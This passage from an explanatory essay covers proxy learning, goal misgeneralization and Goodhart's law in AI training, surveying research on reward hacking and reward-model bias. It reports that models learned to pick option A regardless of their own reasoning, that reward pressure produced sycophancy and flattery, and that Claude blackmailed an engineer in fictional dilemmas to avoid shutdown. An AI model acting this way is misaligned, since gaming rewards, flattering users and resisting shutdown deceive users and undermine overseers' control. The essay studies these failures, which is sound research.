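They then trained 50 copies of an image network on the same data, changing only the seed that fixes the random choices. The copies scored 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points, but their performance varied substantially on images that differed systematically from the training data. In another experiment, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genes of mostly British people, each using different but closely correlated genetic markers. All did about equally well on new British data, but their ranking on that data correlated at only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other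 backgrounds.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these failures from cases where the proxy improves accuracy on the training mix, as grass does when the network often misreads the animal's shape. Every well-trained copy should then have the same defect. When the proxy and target always occur together in training, the copies may differ, so engineers can run a simple check by training several copies and showing each one a cow on a beach. If the copies disagree, the training data did not determine which feature the network would use. Agreement is less informative, because all the copies may rely on grass.

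More recent work suggests that the random seed matters less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to the next piece of text. Early in training the models became more alike, then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones did not, and convergence was weaker for rare words than for common ones. This suggests that large models will make similar predictions about ordinary text whatever their seed, but it does not show that they agree about cases missing from their training, or that the rule they agree on is the intended one.

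### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level of obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin brought a reward, and it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right earned the same reward in every training level.

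When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. Success rates can hide the problem, since an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

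Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and doing so in more levels helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. At first, the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they placed it at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. Under Hume's test, one piece of cheese outside the corner would have been enough to show that the corner was not a reliable guide. A network may need many counterexamples because they affect it through the average reward.

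In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of the trials that forced a real choice. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in training distinguished those two goals.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a way to make better use of rare counterexamples. The training favours levels with high regret, meaning levels where the agent earns much less than it could have. An agent that always runs to the right has low regret when the coin is at the end and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the training concentrates on the levels that separate the two goals. This can increase the influence of a few such levels, but something still has to supply them.

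In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them by reinforcement learning, with the correct answer always at option A. Every rewarded answer was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers in random positions.

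When the correct answer in training was always A, one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right. The same model scored 67% when trained with shuffled answers. Larger Qwen models mostly still solved the problems. This may be because a model that can already solve nearly every problem earns almost the full reward without adopting a new rule. But Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% after shuffled training and only 31% after always-A training, so ability alone does not prevent the failure.

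Some models worked out the right number and chose A anyway. A second language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B had done this on 66% of the test problems, although a stricter check of the final number in its reasoning found only about 19%. Mishra and colleagues had rewarded only the chosen letter and the format, not the reasoning or whether it matched the letter.

They also tried to repair the models with 200 more training steps on mathematics questions with shuffled answers. Some models recovered on mathematics, but the habit often persisted on other subjects. In a small test on those subjects, two of the three retrained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time.

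### Truth and what people believe

Developers train many language models on human judgments of their answers. Such a model could learn to give the true answer or the answer its judges would believe. These answers are the same wherever the judges are correct.

Suppose human raters judge answers to 1,000 questions and are right about all of them. A truthful model and one that tells the raters what they believe both win approval every time, so the ratings don't distinguish them. If the raters are wrong about 50 questions, the truthful model wins approval 950 times and the other model 1,000 times. The correct label on a photo of a cow on sand shows that the grass rule is wrong, but here the labels on those 50 questions are mistaken and reward agreement with the raters. More ratings of the same kind would strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule.

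The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives these two problems different names. In goal misgeneralisation, a system draws the wrong lesson from its training data, as the CoinRun agent did. In goal misspecification, the goal a system is given is itself an imperfect proxy. The report illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at giving correct answers.

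*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the source of the restaurant reviews, also describes a small experiment with no mistaken labels. Researchers trained models on about 20 greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. These examples fit both the rule "confirm correct answers" and the rule "confirm whatever the user proposes". Many of the trained models then confirmed wrong answers too, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. The researchers discarded runs in which this fault did not appear, so the experiment does not show how often it arises.

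The paper calls the fault sycophancy. It can be interpreted as a case of human belief being used as a substitute for truth, but this interpretation is imperfect because a user may propose something they would not believe after checking.

The main experiment tested whether consistency training corrects such faults. Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers when a question is repeated or reworded. Developers like it because people don't have to supply correct answers. In most of the methods, the model labeled new examples and then trained on those labels. These methods reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs and more often made it worse. They reduced reliance on the word "ambiance" in 50% of 173 runs, as expected if they had no systematic effect.

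The result for "ambiance" makes sense if the model uses the word as a shortcut. Such a model will also label new reviews by the word, so its labels contain no evidence against the shortcut. This is an interpretation, as the paper itself attributes the effects of consistency training mainly to how far the new labels differ from the model's usual outputs.

Two other methods compared a question with and without a misleading cue, much like the paired tests of Hume's sixth rule. One trained the model to have the same internal activity in both cases, and the other trained it to give the same output. The first increased reliance on "ambiance" by 9.5 points on average and the second reduced it by 13.2, but with 20 runs each, neither result was statistically clear. The first method clearly increased sycophancy, by 18.8 points. Making two answers match helps only if one of them is good, and the researchers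 think the models were already so sycophantic that even their answers without the cue often showed the fault.

Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in models trained only to predict text, but had almost no effect on versions already trained with human feedback to follow instructions.

### Which alignment training carried over

Anthropic met a related problem in its language model Claude, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptation in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour in the test only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%. But training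 on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with conversations that looked quite different, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations improved the test result as much as some 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In a final step, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. When they left this step out, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

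Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also reduced blackmail, although the stories were not about blackmail. One large mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

"Resist temptation in scenes like these" and "behave well" recommend the same action in all 10,000 transcripts, so a model could learn either. The first result could therefore be read as a shortcut. Kutasov and colleagues instead think the original misbehaviour arose because safety training left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. On that account, the model had learned too little from its safety training, rather than a wrong rule.

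Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, which fits two explanations. The name Claude may have become a cue for good behaviour because it accompanied the safety training, or the unfamiliar name may have taken the model further from anything that training covered. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and the audits cover a finite set of situations.

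### Choosing without a counterexample

A follower of Hume should look for the missing counterexample. The designers can photograph a cow on a beach or move the coin, and until they do, they should not claim to know that grass is irrelevant.

Someone who trusts laws would ask which rule belongs to the best summary of everything people know about cattle. The rule based on anatomy does, although the grass rule gives a shorter summary of these photographs.

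Causal methods also need evidence or assumptions from outside the collection. Sorting the photographs by country would not help if every country supplied only cows on grass and camels on sand. Similarly, records from fifty harbours could not rule out the barometer's needle as a cause of storms. The designers would have to intervene, or state in advance that moving a cow does not change what it is.

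If the goal is a useful system, its designers should first ask whether the missing cases will ever arise. An agent that runs to the right works well on levels with the coin at the end, and a model that reports what people believe is the better choice for forecasting a poll.

The best available step for developers who want a truthful model is to collect questions that most people get wrong but specialists can check, and to reward correct answers. These questions are counterexamples to the rule "say what most people believe". However, a model could answer all of them correctly by learning to say what specialists would confirm. That rule agrees with the truth whenever specialists are right, and developers have no correct labels for questions that nobody can check, so they can't use those questions to distinguish the rule from telling the truth.

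## When acting on the proxy breaks the conjunction

Sometimes a record has no counterexamples because nobody has yet acted on the proxy. In the harbour described earlier, storms come on 20% of days, and the barometer's needle falls before every storm and stays high on calm days. Suppose the port starts paying its harbour master a bonus for every day with a high reading. The harbour master cannot change the weather, but can wedge the needle at a high reading. The needle is then high every day, and storms arrive on 20% of high-reading days instead of none.

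The old records were accurate, because the sailors who read the needle left it alone. The bonus gave someone a reason to move it.

### Goodhart's law and its kinds

The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that a regularity found in statistics tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which trying to raise a proxy can fail to improve what it stands for.

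| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The best exam result in a large school |
| Extremal | Very high scores lie where the old relation no longer holds | A wind gauge in a gale stronger than it was built for |
| Causal | The action changes how proxy and goal are connected | A teacher who alters the grades |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | People who breed cobras to claim a reward for dead ones |

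Wedging the needle is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a causal failure in which someone sets the measure and changes nothing else. It is also adversarial, because the harbour master wants the bonus while the port wants calm weather. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that these kinds of failure often occur together.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has force because, when someone only selects high scores, the proxy can become a weaker guide to the goal without any regularity collapsing.

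### Selecting a high score and setting one

Suppose each candidate for a job has a true value V, and a test gives the score U = V + X, where X is noise. V and X are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. What value should an employer expect from a candidate who scores 4? V and X contribute to the total in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the expected value is 2. In general,

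E(V | U = u) = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2

The next table shows the average result of picking the highest scorer from groups of different sizes.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's value | Highest value in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The gap between the winner's score and value grows with the size of the group, so an employer who takes the scores at face value will be increasingly disappointed. But a larger group still gives a better winner, whose value stays at half the score. An employer could have learned that ratio from good records of past candidates.

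Now suppose that someone takes a candidate at random and changes the recorded score to 4. The candidate is no better than before:

E(V | U = 4) = 2

E(V | do(U = 4)) = 0

Selection has weakened the proxy, while the intervention has made it worthless.

Selection can do more damage when a few errors are very large. Suppose one candidate in a thousand also receives 20 points by mistake. With 100 candidates, the winner's average value is about 1.6. With 10,000, it falls to about 1.1, because the winner is almost certainly one of the ten or so who received the extra points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on how common such extreme errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless and strong when it harms the goal.

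An imperfect proxy need not fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate. The score still ranks the candidates perfectly, so no amount of selection on it does any harm. Errors matter when they favour some candidates over others.

### The brake light

A learner can break a conjunction without being offered a bonus or intending to cheat. In imitation learning, engineers record what an expert sees and does, then train a network to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. The trained network, called a policy, then acts in the expert's place.

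de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, introduce the danger with an imaginary car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Someone who is braking at one moment was usually braking a moment earlier, so in the recordings the light is an excellent sign of braking. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on, and it will do well on held-out recordings of the expert. On the road, it meets a pedestrian while the light is off. It does not brake, so the light stays off. A second network, trained on the same recordings with the dashboard masked, has to rely on the pedestrian and drives well.

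To produce the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the networks' inputs in two simulated control problems and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Every network predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. But the networks that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never performed as well. In Pong, the network that received the previous action played worse than the other network, even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

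They also cite an earlier experiment with simulated driving. A network that received the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, so anyone relying on ordinary testing would have chosen it. But when it drove, it covered only 54% of the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, though the collision counts varied a great deal.

They first train a single network to act with any selection of its inputs hidden, so that it contains one policy for each guess about which inputs matter. They then run different policies and keep the inputs that go with high total reward. On the two control problems, this found the right inputs within tens of attempts. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree, which worked on the control problems but not on the Atari games.

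The problem persists in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and says that each instance has so far needed its own fix, unless the expert is consulted repeatedly, which is expensive. In one well-known case, a driving policy that receives the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers disagree about the diagnosis. Some blame a distribution shift that the policy's own actions add to, and deny that the policy has confused causes. On either account, recordings of the expert leave out the situations that the policy will create.

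### What reward models learn to prefer

Developers often train language models against a proxy that relies on further proxies. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy for what people want, and the reward model may use length or confidence as a proxy for quality.

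A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* has the same structure as the barometer example. A hidden factor, the user's engagement, makes answers both better and longer. The reward model receives the length and a noisy measure of quality. Because the measure is noisy, length adds information about quality, so the model gives it a positive weight w. This weight helps predict which existing answers are good, but padding an answer by ΔL raises its reward by w × ΔL without improving it. A second reward model, fitted by a method for estimating causal effects, correctly gave length a weight near zero, since the simulation was built so that length had no effect on preference.

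Real reward models behave similarly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges. For each of five features, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature. They then rewrote the result back, so that both versions being compared had been rewritten. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of three human judges in 39.4% of cases.

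A reward model's strong preference is not always a mistake. The models disagreed with people least often about lists, in roughly 15% of cases, because people mostly liked the lists too. The models' preference for lists came partly from the training data. When only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Adding counterexamples, in the form of pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse, reduced overall disagreement between the models and people to 32.5%.

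Corrections can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one. The correct answer came in a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a padded one, averaging 477. An older model did no better than chance with the concise version but often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did worse with the padded version and could prefer a concise wrong answer to it. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer expressed with doubt.

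### What happens when a policy trains against the score

These comparisons vary one circumstance at a time, as a follower of Hume would advise, but they cover only answers the researchers chose. Training pushes a policy toward answers that score well, including kinds the test set may not contain.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy with a reward based on a list of criteria. It also tracked a separate "gold" score, its measure of real quality, on medical questions unlike those used in training. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the reward score kept rising to 72%. A developer who checked the policy at step 240 would have found a real improvement and might reasonably have continued training to step 600, by which time the policy had become worse.

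*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a similar earlier finding by Gao and colleagues (2023). The true reward at first grows roughly as √K, where K is the limit on how far training may move a policy from its starting point, but it falls once K is large enough. The true reward does not always rise at first, however. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. As its proxy reward rose, its accuracy on a small held-out set fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. By the end of training, it had lost 43 points of accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

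Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined what happens when developers correct a single fault in the reward. They trained a small language model against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those at the highest λ.

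| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Highest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score well had moved from length to confidence. A simpler mechanism probably contributes, since expressions of doubt add length and the penalty directly discourages it. Either way, measuring only length would have made the correction look successful.

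They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can determine whether a correction has removed a bias, moved the pressure to another feature or gone too far, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. The proof describes four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, in which training leads to different outcomes because the starting policies differ. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need answers from policies trained against the original reward and the corrected one, the true quality of those answers, and a list of features to watch. The pressure can still move to a feature missing from the list. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all of this evidence.

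This limits what a good result on a test set can establish. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a reward model designed to separate causal features from the rest, and the scores it gives test answers hardly vary with the answers' length. This result is encouraging, but it does not on its own show what a policy trained against that model would do.

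### Weak and strong selection

Training a policy may seem more like wedging the needle than like choosing among candidates. In theory, it can be a form of selection. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of training with human feedback:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. The optimised model can produce only answers that the original model could have produced, but it produces high-reward answers more often. A simpler procedure, best-of-N, draws N answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

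Shapira and colleagues studied questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30 to 40% of the questions, reward models scored agreement higher on average. As N increased, best-of-N selection produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others, as the average scores predicted.

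The average can mislead when selection is strong, because strong selection depends on the few highest scores. Suppose half of a model's responses correct the user and always score 1. The other half agree with the user and score 0, except for one in a hundred, which score 5. The responses that correct the user have a much higher average score, but the highest-scoring responses all agree with the user.

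| Responses drawn | Chance that the winner agrees with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 500 | 92% |

A test with four responses would show that selection nearly eliminates the fault. But with 500, the sample usually includes at least one of the rare high-scoring responses, which is then selected.

### When the company was watching

OpenAI has described two failures of this sort in its own products. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins. The company had rewarded one version of the model for a playful, "nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit spread to answers without the nerdy setting, and some of the model's own outputs then became training examples for later models.

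Few testers would have thought to vary the number of goblins in an answer. People noticed the habit only because the models had produced so many answers. OpenAI could then compare answers with and without the words.

Watching the policy act is not enough if the observers rely on the same proxy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to this behaviour. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, then began to withdraw it three days later. The trial included the model's own actions, but it measured success partly by thumbs-up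 ratings, which can favour agreement.

### Interventions as more experience

The wedged needle, like the stuck needle discussed earlier, gives Hume's test a counterexample that passive records lack. The test can cover a trained policy in the same way, provided the experiments include the policy's own actions under as much optimisation as developers will later use, and measure the goal by something other than the proxy.

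An interventionist can claim to do better, because someone who knows that air pressure drives both the needle and the weather can predict that wedging the needle will not prevent a storm. They can also predict that bending the needle, painting it or pumping air into the instrument's case will not prevent one, without trying each. The designers of the length penalty lacked comparable knowledge of what else changes when answers become shorter.

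A Humean would reply that people first learned about air pressure by experiment. They watched what happened when they moved needles and changed the pressure in closed vessels, and each trial was one event followed by another. On this view, an intervention is more experience, of the kind Hume told inquirers to seek through new experiments. The remedy of de Haan and colleagues is compatible with both views. They describe it as a search for the true causal structure by intervention, but it works by running policies and recording which ones get more reward.

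The interventionist can answer that only some experiences count as interventions. If the harbour master pushes the needle down only on mornings with black clouds, storms will follow most of the pushes, and a naive observer will conclude that pushing the needle brings storms. To recognise this as a bad experiment, the observer must already suspect that the clouds influence both the harbour master and the weather. Hume's followers can propose pushing the needle on days chosen by coin toss. That would work, but only because the coin has no connection with the weather, and our belief that it has none is itself a causal belief, though Hume would say we learned this from experience too.

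The Humean better explains where causal knowledge comes from, though the interventionist has the better account of why we can learn more from one well-chosen trial than from fifty years of records. But a causal diagram alone doesn't show how strong an effect will be. More detail can improve a short answer and spoil a long one, much as Hume warned that more heat eventually turns pleasure into pain. An interventionist who knew that detail improves answers would still have to find out how much is too much, and a trial with only slightly longer answers could be misleading.
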